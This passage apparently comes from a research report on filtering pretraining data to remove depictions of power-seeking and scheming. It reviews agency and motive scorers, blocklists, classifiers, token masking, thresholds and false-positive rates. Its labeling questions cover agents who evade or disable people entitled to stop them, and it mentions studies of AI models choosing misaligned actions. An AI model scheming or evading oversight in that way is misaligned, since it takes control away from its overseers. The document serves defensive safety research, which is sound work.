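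Labelers in other studies also often disagreed. For *Connotation Frames* (2015), which started this line of work, Rashkin, Singh and Choi collected fifteen ratings per verb on questions such as how the writer seems to feel about the subject, and got an average alpha of 0.25. *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020) replaced the placeholders with complete newspaper sentences in English, Spanish and Russian. Labelers gave opposite labels in only 7.5 percent of comparisons, but often split between neutral and something stronger. The researchers considered this natural for a subjective question, and wrote that very high agreement would suggest they had oversimplified the task.

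Noisy scores can be good enough when they are averaged over thousands of sentences, because many of the errors cancel out. Sap and colleagues used such scores on 772 film scripts and still found that male characters were portrayed with clearly more agency than female ones. A filter has to classify each document separately, so it doesn't benefit from this averaging.

Verb lists also score a verb the same way in every context. If Macbeth waits for Duncan to fall asleep, "waits" marks him as passive even though he is about to murder Duncan.

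Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026), in *Framing War Across Languages*, applied the verb lists to Wikipedia articles in 20 languages about 2,542 battles from 158 wars since 1900. They translated the articles into English and used software to extract who did what to whom. Each verb then added +1, 0 or −1 to the power and agency scores of the people, armies and countries involved. The Japanese, Hebrew and Russian editions portrayed their own side as more powerful than its enemies, while the Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese editions portrayed theirs as less powerful.

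Much of this seems to reflect who won. Across the 20 languages, the share of battles won by a language community's side correlated at 0.95 with how much more power its edition attributed to that side than to the enemy. Xia and Gomez-Zara call the correlations exploratory because there are only 20 languages. The Japanese side won 61 percent of its battles and the Arabic side 31 percent. A filter that removed passages with high power scores would therefore tend to cut descriptions of the victors' actions while keeping those of the defeated side's suffering, whether the victors were invading or repelling an invasion.

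Lists that cover more than verbs have the same weakness and can also introduce bias. Mendelsohn and colleagues also used a list of 20,000 English words scored from 0 to 1 for dominance. The highest-scoring words include "leadership", "success" and "govern", and the lowest include "frail" and "penniless", so a filter for dominance might remove civics textbooks and business news first. The same list scores words for pleasantness, with "heterosexual" at 0.561 and "homosexual" at 0.333. Mendelsohn and colleagues thought this probably reflected bias among the raters, and left such terms out when they calculated the average pleasantness of newspaper paragraphs. A developer who filtered text using the unadjusted list would introduce the raters' bias into the corpus.

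### Scoring sentences in context

A word list can't distinguish a politician who runs for office from a car that runs on gasoline. *BERTAgent* (Nikadon, Suitner and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of the same name that can. The tool is RoBERTa, a small language model, trained further on text that human coders had rated for agency. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training samples were generated from existing dictionaries of agency words. Both papers define agency in terms of pursuing and achieving goals.

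The documentation for BERTAgent lists some scores, which run roughly from −1 to 1:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| "striving to achieve my goals" | 0.73 |
| "this politician runs for office and he will lead us" | 0.58 |
| "hard working individual" | 0.44 |
| "this car runs on gasoline with lead" | −0.03 |
| "struggling to survive" | −0.52 |
| "hardly working individual" | −0.57 |
| "struggling to achieve my goals" | −0.67 |

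In four validation studies, Nikadon and colleagues found that BERTAgent's scores agreed more closely with other measures of agency than earlier tools' scores did (convergent validity), and were easier to tell apart from measures of something else (discriminant validity). BERTAgent is well validated as a measure of how effective and motivated someone sounds, which is different from whether they have goals. The people "striving" and "struggling" to achieve their goals would both count as agents under the labeling guide, yet their scores are at opposite ends of the table.

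In *Semantic Agency Patterns Signal Depressive Experiences*, Witkowska, Beneda and colleagues (2026) applied BERTAgent to 17,664 tweets and 3,033 Reddit posts about the period after childbirth. On a scale adjusted to run from −100 to 100, a sentence about sinking deeper and deeper scored about −47, and one about proudly running a first kilometer scored 56. Posts about depressive experiences scored lower in both datasets. The result is plausible and may be useful in medicine, but it is worrying for an agency filter. A developer who removed the highest-scoring passages would delete writing by people who are coping, and the model would then learn about people disproportionately from those who feel helpless.

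Removing agentic language in favor of caring language would not single out schemers either. Psychologists often contrast "agentic" traits, such as drive, with "communal" ones, such as warmth. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024), a study of social bias, used ChatGPT to write sentences of each type, which two native English speakers then labeled agentic, communal or neutral. By this distinction, a charity director who doubles donations would probably sound agentic and a swindler who comforts a widow to get at her savings communal.

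BERTAgent's documentation recommends it for short utterances, which limits its use on a corpus because a single sentence rarely reveals a scheme. BERTAgent is also less transparent than a word list, though researchers can partly fix this by finding out which words produce a score. Aghababaei and colleagues compared several ways to do this and chose integrated gradients. This method starts from a blank input, moves in small steps toward the real sentence, and sums how strongly each word affects the score along the way. The words' contributions add up to the difference between the sentence's score and the blank input's score. A developer could use the same method on a corpus filter, for example to check whether it removed a passage because of "overthrow" or "goals".

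### Scoring motives and choices

Psychologists have also tried to measure the desire for power. In the traditional method, people write short stories about ambiguous pictures, and trained coders mark imagery that expresses a need for power, achievement or friendship. David Winter, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, adapted the scoring to running text, including American presidents' inaugural addresses. His coders look for passages in which someone affects others by using force, controlling or persuading them, impressing them, provoking strong emotions, or giving unrequested help. Coders normally practice until they closely match expert scoring.

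Nilsson and colleagues automated this work in *Automatic Implicit Motive Codings Are at Least as Accurate as Humans' and 99% Faster* (2025), using language models trained on about 85,000 coded sentences. This is the best starting point for a developer who wants to find text that focuses heavily on influence. But the definition is much broader than the power-seeking a filter would target. It covers a grandmother who gives unwanted advice, and most teachers, coaches and campaigners. Winter's method was also meant to reveal the motives of the writer or speaker, and it has no category for whether a character's control goes beyond their role.

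The MACHIAVELLI benchmark comes closer to measuring conduct. Pan and colleagues built it for *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023) from 134 text adventure games in which the player chooses each action from a menu. They used language models to label more than half a million scenes, and found the models more accurate than human annotators. The labels cover power-seeking, harm to other characters' well-being, and ethical violations such as deception, so researchers can tally these behaviors as an AI player pursues a high score.

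These labels separate gaining power from the means of gaining it, as the labeling guide does. A classifier trained on them might work well on interactive fiction, but nobody seems to have tested whether it would work on a biography of Bismarck or a forum argument. Games present clear choices with visible consequences, whereas a historian may take a chapter to establish that a minister misled parliament.

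### Agency across a pretraining corpus

Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, scored the kind of text a filter would have to handle. Their sample came from Dolma, an open pretraining corpus of more than three trillion tokens, and consisted of web pages, news, Wikipedia articles, Reddit posts and mostly older books from Project Gutenberg. They wanted to know how much storytelling the corpus contains and where, and they broke narrative down into agency, setting and events.

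The researchers extracted about 51 million three-sentence passages from 15 million documents, and one of them annotated 400 passages by hand. They tested three large language models on half of the annotated passages and chose Gemma 4 to label 25,000 more, mainly because it was cheap and good enough. They then used Gemma's labels to train NarraBERT, a pair of small RoBERTa classifiers, and tested it on the other half. Finally, they ran NarraBERT on about 13 million passages from 3.7 million documents. A developer of a corpus filter would probably follow similar steps, because running a large model over trillions of tokens is expensive.

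Five of their scores concern agency. Each runs from 1 (not central to the passage) to 5 (extremely central):

| Score | What it measures | Alpha between humans | Alpha between NarraBERT and humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focalization | How far one character's perspective shapes the passage | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Emotion | A character's feelings | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Cognition | A character's thoughts, reasoning and goals | 0.78 | 0.72 |
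| Change of state | A change in a character's condition | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Conflict | Opposition between characters, within one, or against outside forces | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Agreement between human annotators averaged 0.75 on the 122 passages that a second person also labeled, and their labels differed by an average of 0.61 of a point. NarraBERT's agreement with humans averaged 0.71 for agency, and 0.68 for agency and setting together. According to the main text, the classifier was trained on Gemma's labels and the test passages were held out, but according to an appendix, it was trained on the hand-annotated passages. If the appendix is right, the classifier's figures are probably too high.

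Even so, people agreed on these scores far better than crowdworkers did on verbs. The alphas aren't strictly comparable because the questions differ, but the labelers also had more to work with. They saw whole passages with a short machine-written description of the document, and they had detailed scales and spent several months refining how to apply them. This suggests that people can label agency fairly consistently if developers spend that long on the instructions.

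Johnson and colleagues use "agency" in yet another sense, measuring how fully a text presents a character's experience. A passage in which a woman walks through a crowd scores 1 for focalization, and one in which she scans the faces, certain that someone is watching her, scores 5. Scores for focalization, emotion and cognition have an average correlation of 0.75, so they mostly measure access to a character's inner life. A terse report that a general arrested the cabinet and closed the newspapers would score low on all three.

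The main finding about agency is that scores cluster near the floor of 1. This suggests that most pretraining text shows agents from the outside, so a model may learn a good deal of its strategy and politics from passages that barely mention what anyone was thinking. Low-scoring documents can still contain agents, as the general would still count as one under the labeling guide, so the scores don't show that an agency filter would remove little.

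The differences between kinds of text support this reading. Reddit and Gutenberg score high on focalization and conflict, and Wikipedia scores low on both. Among topics, literature and social life score high on focalization, while history scores low. A filter that targeted inner life would therefore remove novels, personal blogs and requests for family advice, but keep much of the history. Text on crime and law scores high on conflict but low on focalization. One passage that Johnson and colleagues print from this category is a court report about a woman who demanded to know who had her handbag and then punched someone, which was violent but not an attempt to gain power.

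The scheme also defines conflict broadly enough to include struggles with one's conscience, the weather and faulty technology, so a stranded climber could score as high as a usurper.

The Dolma study gives developers a good reason to score individual passages rather than remove whole categories, such as all creative writing. Johnson and colleagues found that narrative scores vary nearly as much within a category, on average, as across the whole sample. With the standard deviation of the whole sample set at 1, the average was 0.96 within a source, 0.92 within a topic and 0.89 within a format, such as a tutorial or a user review. Squaring these figures suggests that source explains roughly 8 percent of the variance, topic 15 percent and format 21 percent. Reddit and creative writing, which a developer might be most tempted to remove, are slightly more varied than the whole sample, at 1.09 and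 1.01. Only dry categories are fairly uniform, such as Wikipedia at 0.68 and technical documentation at 0.31.

These numbers don't measure how common any kind of agency is in raw pretraining text, because Johnson and colleagues deliberately oversampled stories. For three quarters of the large sample, they drew only passages that an earlier classifier had judged more likely than not to be narrative. They also left out source code, mathematics and scientific papers. Comparisons between sources such as Reddit and Wikipedia are still informative, but a developer can't estimate how much a filter would remove by multiplying a rate from this sample by the size of Dolma. Even this story-heavy sample scores near the bottom of the scale for agency, so raw Dolma presumably scores lower.

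The study also did not test whether a model's behavior depends on the amount of narrative in its corpus. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, offer some indirect evidence that narrative scores correspond to features inside models. They found features in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 that were more active on texts rated higher for agency, events and world-building, and disabled them. This made the models worse at predicting text, especially highly narrative text. In Gemma and Llama, it also reduced performance on story completion and questions about narratives more than disabling random features did, with no comparable loss on elementary science questions.

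This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to remove one sort of material without harming everything else, though disabling parts of a trained model is very different from never showing it the text. The result for agency was also weaker. Disabling the features most associated with agency had only some preferential effect on the agency of the stories the models wrote. One Llama feature strongly linked to agency is described as "expressions of personal growth and emotional experiences", which is far from power-seeking.

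### What the instruments leave out

Existing tools would miss the betrayal in the story of Linda and David, because it depends on a connection between David's private ambition and a letter that looks polite, and none of them is designed to detect such a connection. If the text says that David wrote Linda a reference, a verb list would count "wrote" as an ordinary active verb, and BERTAgent would probably score the sentence as mildly agentic or neutral. NarraBERT might give a high cognition score to a passage in which David weighs his own chances, but it would do the same if he were deciding honestly whether Linda was ready.

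The labeling guide asks five questions about a passage, and the available instruments cover them very unevenly:

| Question | Closest existing measure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Cognition scores from Johnson and colleagues; Nikadon and colleagues' goal-oriented language | A test of whether the agent plans several steps ahead |
| Control | Verb ratings from Sap and colleagues; power-motive coding | Whether the control goes beyond the agent's role |
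| Means | MACHIAVELLI's labels for deception and harm | Validation outside games |
| Oversight | None | Whether the agent evades or disables people entitled to stop it |
| Approval | Ratings of the writer's attitude from *Connotation Frames* | A judgment about the whole passage instead of one verb |

Developers can therefore borrow validated measures of inner life, goal-oriented language and interest in influence. They would have to create and validate their own measures of scheming and resistance to control, which are the main reasons for wanting a filter. They would also have to do this for the distinction between depicting, explaining and acting, although the format labels in the Dolma study at least separate tutorials from creative writing. Work on identifying AI agents is slightly more advanced. In *Thesis Proposal*, Ryazanov and Björklund are developing ways to detect when news articles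 attribute agency to AI systems, using coverage from around the release of ChatGPT. They define agency as the freedom and capacity to act, which covers both helpful chatbots and those that escape control.

The borrowed measures could still save labelers a lot of work. Power-seeking passages are probably rare, so labelers who read a random sample would spend most of their time on irrelevant text such as recipes and product pages. A developer could instead give them passages that score high for cognition, conflict and power imagery. But that selection would favor stories over manifestos, phishing emails and terse reports of coups, so the labelers would also need to read a random sample to find what the scores missed.

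## Building the filter

The least computationally demanding filter is a blocklist, a list of words or word combinations that flag any document containing them. Checking a web page against thousands of terms takes almost no compute, and anyone can look up which term caused a page to be removed. A classifier needs more compute and its decisions are harder to explain, but it can take context into account. Tice and colleagues built their AI-only filter entirely from a blocklist, so it is a good test of how well word matching works on its own.

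### A blocklist for misbehaving AIs

Tice and colleagues wrote their list by hand, adding terms that tended to occur in discussions of misaligned AI, such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator". The finished list has 685 terms in nine categories:

| Category | Terms | Examples | When a term removes a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional AIs | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet | Always |
| AI safety organizations | 29 | MIRI, Redwood Research | Always |
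| AI companies | 9 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Always |
| General AI terms | 151 | large language models, transformer | Always |
| Intelligent entities | 128 | AI, robot, autonomous system | With a term from any row below |
| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, manipulates, deceives | With an intelligent entity |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, misaligned, evil | With an intelligent entity |
| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | With an intelligent entity |
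| Terms for existential risk | 33 | existential risk, extinction | With an intelligent entity |

The last five rows allow 43,008 word pairs, and the two words can be anywhere in the document. The software also ignores capitalization. "Transformer" is the name of the network design behind most language models, but a power company's notice about a blown transformer would presumably match too.

To check the list, the researchers used the 529 documents they had labeled by hand, 230 of which were targets. Most were either pages containing science-fiction terms from DCLM, the web corpus they used for pretraining, or writing about AI safety, including posts from the forum LessWrong. They wanted the list to flag all 230 targets, a recall of 100 percent, but less than 10 percent of the training data. The final version flagged 9.30 percent of the pretraining data and 7.88 percent of the data for midtraining,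 a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses higher-quality text.

Full recall on those 230 documents is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers designed and tested the list on the same documents. Even if the list had caught every target in a fresh random sample of 230, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 1.3 percent. The sample also wasn't random. The researchers assembled it partly by searching for science-fiction terms, so it was unlikely to include a plainly worded story about a nameless machine.

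The list also removed much text unrelated to rogue machines. According to Tice and colleagues, the flagged documents are mainly technical documents, articles and essays about science, software, biology and ecology, and military and government matters. One of the most frequent triggers was the pair "agents" and "risk", which also matches an article on infectious agents or a page for insurance agents. One removed article praises AI for helping to diagnose cancer, then lists six uses that ethical developers should avoid. The researchers call the approach "likely unsuitable for production training runs" and suggest that others try classifiers or multi-stage filters.

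### Replacing "robot" with "king"

A developer who wanted a power-seeking filter could keep the negative words and add human entities such as "king", "general" and "company". Here is what would happen to some invented sentences, using only the negative words in the table above:

| Sentence | Matching pair | Rule | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company set its sales goals for the spring. | company, goals | Remove | Keep |
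| In general, the north path is more dangerous after rain. | general, dangerous | Remove | Keep |
| Frost kills young king palms. | king, kills | Remove | Keep |
| The king deceives his council and locks the rightful heir in a tower. | king, deceives | Remove | Remove |
| The king asked his brothers to supper and had the doors barred behind them. | None | Keep | Remove |
| She waited until the chairman was abroad, then changed the locks and the signatures at the bank. | None | Keep | Remove |

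The rule gets one sentence in six right. Requiring both words to be in the same sentence wouldn't help, because the first three sentences already contain both. Longer lists of negative words would catch the sentences about the supper and the bank only by including words like "barred" and "signatures", and the filter would then also remove pages about windows and petitions.

The original rule stays within its limit because words for AI are fairly uncommon. A rule that requires two words can't flag more documents than contain the rarer one, so that part of the list never flags a page that doesn't mention an intelligent entity, however many negative words the researchers add. "Company" and "general" don't limit the number of flagged pages in the same way, because nearly every business page contains the first and the second is an ordinary adjective.

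The terms that remove a document on their own have no good human equivalents either. A page that mentions Skynet is very probably about a hostile AI, but "Caesar" can also mean a salad and "Napoleon" a pastry, and most pages that mention Macbeth are probably theater listings, school notes and reviews. More specific words such as "junta" and "usurp" would wrongly remove fewer documents, but they would miss most scheming outside politics and the military, including David's scheming against Linda.

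The blocklist in effect filters by topic. It catches text about AI, including depictions of misbehaving AIs, along with a good deal of text that merely resembles it. Power-seeking by people isn't tied to a topic, so a filter for it has to classify text by what the people in it are doing.

### A blocklist followed by a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) wanted to train models that know little about the biology relevant to biological weapons. They used a blocklist to choose which documents to pass to a classifier. As a harmless stand-in for dangerous material, they used an existing set of 24,453 scientific papers that experts had selected.

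The researchers had a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract technical terms from 15,231 of these papers and then check that each term was relevant on its own. They kept a term only if at least 40 percent of its occurrences in their collection of biology papers were in target papers. This left 6,178 terms, such as "firefly luciferase" and "viral evolution".

The filter then works in two stages:

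1. Software counts the blocklist terms in each document. Documents with fewer than two stay in the corpus without further checks, which settles about 92 percent of them.
2. A small classifier, ModernBERT, reads the rest in chunks and removes a document if any chunk scores above the threshold.

On labeled test documents, the blocklist flagged 98 percent of the targets (recall), and 58 percent of the documents it flagged were targets (precision). When the researchers added ordinary web pages to the test, precision fell to 44 percent. The other 56 percent were flagged wrongly, and the classifier is meant to keep some of them in the pretraining data.

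Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training. In the version that worked best overall, the blocklist alone filtered the main pretraining text, and both stages filtered the midtraining text. The resulting model's score on questions about the removed subject fell from 43 to 34 percent, where guessing would score 25 percent. Its average on four general tests rose slightly, from 56 to 58 percent.

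The two-stage filter still removed some unexpected documents, including a news report on oil prices that mentioned a Covid variant and a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. O'Brien and colleagues write that their filters probably have high false positive rates.

A blocklist like theirs would weaken a power-seeking filter, because any target it lets through never reaches the classifier, and a list of words will miss power-seeking described in ordinary language. A developer can probably leave the blocklist out. Running ModernBERT on the 8.42 percent of pretraining documents that the blocklist flagged took about 0.2 percent of the training computation. With the same computation per document, running it on all of them would take about 2.6 percent. The share would be smaller for a larger model, since the classifier wouldn't have to grow with it.

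### What to train the classifier on

Almost all the expert-labeled documents available to O'Brien and colleagues were scientific papers, and a classifier trained on them might have missed the same facts in a lecture or an exam. So they had a language model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. They also added about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had flagged and Llama had then judged. The final training set had 198,184 documents, about a third of them targets. Preparing it took roughly two thirds of all the computation the filter needed.

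The harmless examples matter as much as the targets. The researchers included tens of thousands of papers on general biology, so the classifier had to distinguish dangerous biology from ordinary biology. For power-seeking, the equivalent would be text on the same subjects in which no one exceeds their authority. If the training set contrasted coups with recipes, the classifier would learn to recognize politics rather than power-seeking. The training set needs coups alongside lawful changes of government, and Bismarck's unauthorized taxes alongside his health insurance.

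Anthropic's filter for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons shows what can go wrong with artificial examples. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to recognize such text. The method that needed the least compute searched for the names of dangerous things. Another compared how well two models predicted a document. One of the models had been trained on weapons text, so it was expected to predict similar text much better than the other. The two best methods were a small language model fine-tuned on labeled examples and a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written instructions about what counts as harmful.

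Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents, so they had language models write some. The harmful ones answered questions from a test of weapons-related knowledge, and the harmless ones answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist has a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.98, which gives an F1 of 0.73. On Anthropic's artificial documents, the large model reached an F1 of 0.96 and the small one 0.94.

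The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues tried scanning everything with the small model and using the large one as a second step. In the pretraining experiment, this combination performed worse than the small model alone, and the resulting model showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones, and that a prompt may not capture a nuanced definition of harm as well as labeled examples do.

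They chose the small model alone. At the threshold they selected, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the accuracy above chance. Performance on ordinary science, code and prose did not drop significantly.

The failure of the two-step version suggests that a filter for power-seeking could also fail, because the definition of power-seeking depends on roles and entitlements. Pasting the labeling guide into a prompt and testing the result on invented stories would probably give a high F1, since a language model asked to invent power-seekers may well produce usurpers who explain their plans aloud, and these are easy to find. The test should instead use real documents that people have labeled, including dry histories and office memos.

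### From a topic to a trait

Both weapons filters show that developers can scan hundreds of millions of documents with little compute, remove a specialized subject and keep most of a model's other abilities. Developers should be able to use the same engineering to filter out depictions of power-seeking, but there is less reason to expect the same results.

Writing about ambition and deceit is harder to filter than writing about virology, partly because it uses ordinary words. Virology has thousands of terms that rarely occur elsewhere, which help both classifiers and blocklists. Labeled data on power-seeking is also scarcer. The biology papers came from a project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and no comparable collection exists for power-seeking by people.

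Mistakes would also be harder to notice than with a weapons filter. If a weapons filter removes too much, the damage should appear first in related subjects such as chemistry and biology, which Anthropic's researchers tested specifically. Material related to power-seeking includes history, economics, law, business and most fiction. A filter could do moderate damage in all of these areas without noticeably changing the average score on a few general tests.

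The most serious doubt is whether filtering can remove a tendency like power-seeking. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as scientific facts, from propensities, such as a tendency to write toxic text or comply with harmful requests. They compared their success in filtering out knowledge with other teams' attempts to filter out toxic and harmful text, which sometimes left the finished model easier to manipulate. One of those models, which they tested themselves, didn't consistently resist attempts to retrain it for harmful purposes. They suspect that precise facts come from a small set of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A propensity needs no precise knowledge, and a model may have to understand bad behavior to avoid it. Power-seeking seems to be a propensity, since a model doesn't need to have read about any particular coup to prefer staying in control.

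That explanation is speculative, and one result counts against applying it too broadly. The blocklist for AI text made a model choose misaligned actions less often, so filtering can apparently change at least some propensities. But it removed nearly everything about AI, which has its own vocabulary. Chen and colleagues suggest extending their method to similar material on misalignment, namely research papers that describe how AIs could scheme or sabotage, and documents that encourage such behavior. That looks like a manageable extension of a weapons filter. Removing every depiction of a human schemer would be a different task, and no existing result suggests that it would work.

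### How much to remove at a time

*Deep Ignorance* removes an entire document if a single chunk scores too high. This makes sense for weapons, because a long article may contain one dangerous procedure. For power-seeking, the same rule would discard an 800-page history of Prussia because of one telegram. The labeling guide avoids this by scoring passages, but smaller units are possible.

*FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) filters web pages line by line to remove low-quality text. GPT-4o mini labeled the lines of 20,000 documents, and a small classifier was trained on those labels to do the same at scale. This works well for lines unrelated to their neighbors, such as a menu in the middle of an article, but sentences in a story depend on each other much more.

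Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, went down to single tokens. They tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving biology, again as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge. Labeling millions of tokens by hand would be hopeless, so they used features inside an existing model, Gemma 2 9B:

1. A language model wrote a description of what each feature responds to, and another picked out the medical ones. After discarding unreliable descriptions, the researchers had about 600.
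2. They labeled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it unusually strongly.
3. They extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated any of the features even weakly, and repeated this until nothing changed. The aim was to catch all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".
4. They trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and ran it on the whole corpus.

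The classifier combines a model that reads the text forward with one that reads it backward, since a word like "virus" may refer to medicine or computing depending on the words on either side. It has 224 million parameters and reached an F1 of 0.894 when classifying individual tokens. A similar classifier for whole documents reached 0.941, but the two tasks have different labels, so the higher score doesn't mean that filtering documents works better.

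Filtering tokens worked much better than removing whole documents. It made models equally bad at predicting medical text, with less harm to their prediction of biology text. Hiding medical tokens left the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, as bad at medical text as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For removing whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30.

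There are two ways to filter a token. In removal, a blank marker takes its place. In loss masking, the model still reads the token but gets no training on predicting it. The difference would matter a great deal for history. Take this invented passage:

"Bismarck shortened the king's telegram until it read like a snub, and gave it to the newspapers. The French were furious, and France declared war within a week."

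If the filter blanks out the first sentence, the model learns that Paris became furious for no visible reason. With masking, the sentence about the telegram stays in the model's context, and the model is trained to predict the fury and the war but not to compose the trick that led to them. Rathi and Radford treat this as a possible weakness when the masked text is about weapons, because the model may still come to understand it. For a developer who wants to preserve history, it would be an advantage. Masking therefore looks like the best candidate of the methods tested so far for a filter that spares strategy and politics, but whether it would weaken a disposition to scheme is unknown.

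But the classifier first has to find the sentence. The word "catheter" marks text as medical wherever it occurs, while "shortened", "gave" and "newspapers" describe a deception only in combination. Vetter and colleagues found internal features that respond to villains and domination. These could supply labels, but they might respond more strongly to melodrama than to a historian's flat account of the same conduct. In a longer book, the motive and the act may also be chapters apart, and a classifier that reads only a short stretch of text cannot connect them.

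Rathi and Radford expected that features might be too crude for harder subjects, so they also had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents and gave every token the label of its passage. Classifiers trained this way were only slightly worse. A developer could therefore label passages using the guide and train a classifier on them to identify which tokens matter. These labels may be less accurate for deception than for medicine, because a chapter containing one deception is mostly about other things, while a medical document consists largely of medical sentences. Rathi and Radford write that their results probably extend to stories about misaligned AIs, but they didn't test this, and they don't discuss human schemers.

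### Where to set the threshold

Thresholds from different projects can't be compared, because a classifier's score is not the probability that a document is a target. *Deep Ignorance* removed anything that scored above 0.0105, while Anthropic selected a threshold of 0.939. The amount of text a threshold removes is more informative. In *Deep Ignorance*, the 0.0105 threshold removed about 5 percent of the midtraining documents, and raising it to 0.5 reduced that to 2 percent.

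Rathi and Radford normally used the threshold with the highest F1, which weights precision and recall equally. They also tried thresholds that removed 3 to 50 percent of all tokens. Randomly corrupting some of the classifier's decisions made filtering much less effective, even at low error rates. A very low threshold can partly compensate for a poor classifier, because it removes nearly all of the unwanted text but leaves at least some of everything else. A large enough model can still learn from what is left, but using such a low threshold also made the models worse in general.

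EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post concludes from its experiments that filters more often remove too little than too much. The team's blocklist discarded nearly a tenth of the text with little effect on most tests. For power-seeking, starting with a lighter filter seems better. A single missed document can reveal a dangerous procedure, but a disposition presumably builds up over many texts, so missing some of them should matter less. A general knowledge test would also barely register the loss of a tenth of political history. A developer could begin with a high threshold that removes only the clearest cases, train a small model, and lower the threshold if the model's behavior doesn't change. This argument would fail if capable models can pick up a disposition from a handful of examples. Rathi and Radford raise a similar worry about capabilities.

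### What fills the gap

Removing text makes a corpus smaller, and a model trained on less text may behave differently for that reason alone. Researchers have therefore used different methods to make up for the removed text.

Tice and colleagues replaced the removed text with random documents that had survived the filter. Their filtered model trained on 500 billion tokens, of which 453.5 billion were unique. Anthropic started with a larger pool and took enough surviving documents to match the size of the unfiltered set. O'Brien and colleagues used only replacement documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific writing about the same.

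Replacing removed text with random documents would be a poor choice for a power-seeking filter. Average web pages would take the place of chapters on civil wars, and the corpus would gradually contain less history and more shopping pages. Following the *Deep Ignorance* approach, a developer would instead replace a removed history with another history that the classifier had approved. This would preserve the amount of history in the corpus, but the selection would be skewed toward reigns without power seizures, and the model might conclude that rulers usually give up power willingly. Masking individual sentences would largely avoid this problem, because the rest of each book would stay in place.

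### The cost of a large model as judge

All of these classifiers are small because running a large model over a whole corpus used to be too expensive. Clarke's September 2024 estimate of 4.3 percent of GPT-3's training cost is now mainly of historical interest. Reading the 500 billion tokens without rewriting any would have cost $37,500, or about 0.9 percent, at the prices Clarke used.

That share depends heavily on the model being trained. Tice and colleagues spent about $35,000 to train each of their models. At 2024 prices, having a language model read their corpus once would have cost more than that, so a blocklist was the obvious choice for a small research group.

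Prices have since fallen 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) by David Roodman and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, prices would have fallen by a factor of 169 in the two years since Clarke's estimate, bringing the $37,500 down to about $220.

A careful judge would cost more than this, because it has to read the surrounding text and work through the questions in the labeling guide. Suppose it reads each passage with an equal amount of context and writes one token of reasoning for every three tokens of the passage. At Clarke's prices, this would have cost $125,000 for 500 billion tokens. After two years of falling prices at Epoch's trend, it would cost about $740, or around $22,000 for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

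These figures are rough. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that prices fall between 3-fold and 1,000-fold per year, depending on the task and the level of performance. Even at the slowest rate, the careful judge would now cost about $12,000 for Clarke's corpus, a tenth of the 2024 price. But these estimates are for a fixed level of ability, so if only the newest models can tell whether a minister overstepped, a developer will pay the newest models' prices.

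Developers can also reduce the number of documents the judge reads. *TBDFiltering* (2026) presents a method that arranges documents in a tree of groups, has a judge assess a small number of them, and predicts the quality of the rest. It needs few judgments when the tree divides into branches that are almost entirely good or almost entirely bad. Spam and product manuals may well separate this way, but depictions of power-seeking probably don't if they resemble the narrative traits that Johnson and colleagues measured, which varied nearly as much within a topic as across their whole sample. A branch of royal biographies would contain both usurpers and dutiful heirs, so the judge would have to read most of the biographies.

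## Counting the false positives

A filter can keep 98 percent of ordinary documents, and most of what it removes can still be ordinary, because ordinary documents far outnumber targets, the documents it is meant to remove. In an invented example, a corpus has 500 million documents, 0.5 percent of which are targets. The filter removes 95 percent of the targets (its recall) and wrongly removes 2 percent of the other documents (its false positive rate).

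| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 2,375,000 | 125,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Other documents | 9,950,000 | 487,550,000 | 497,500,000 |
| Total | 12,325,000 | 487,675,000 | 500,000,000 |

Only 2.375 million of the 12.325 million removed documents are targets, a precision of about 19 percent. The corpus size is realistic, since O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on about 410 million documents. The 0.5 percent share of power-seeking documents is a guess, because nobody seems to have measured how common they are in pretraining text.

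### How rare targets lower precision

The general formula is:

precision = (recall × share of targets) ÷ (recall × share of targets + false positive rate × share of other documents)

Improving recall hardly helps, because even a filter that found every target would have a precision of only 20 percent in this example. To reach 90 percent precision at the original recall, the filter could remove only one ordinary document for every nine targets it removed, or about 264,000 ordinary documents in total. That is a false positive rate of about 0.05 percent, nearly forty times lower than before.

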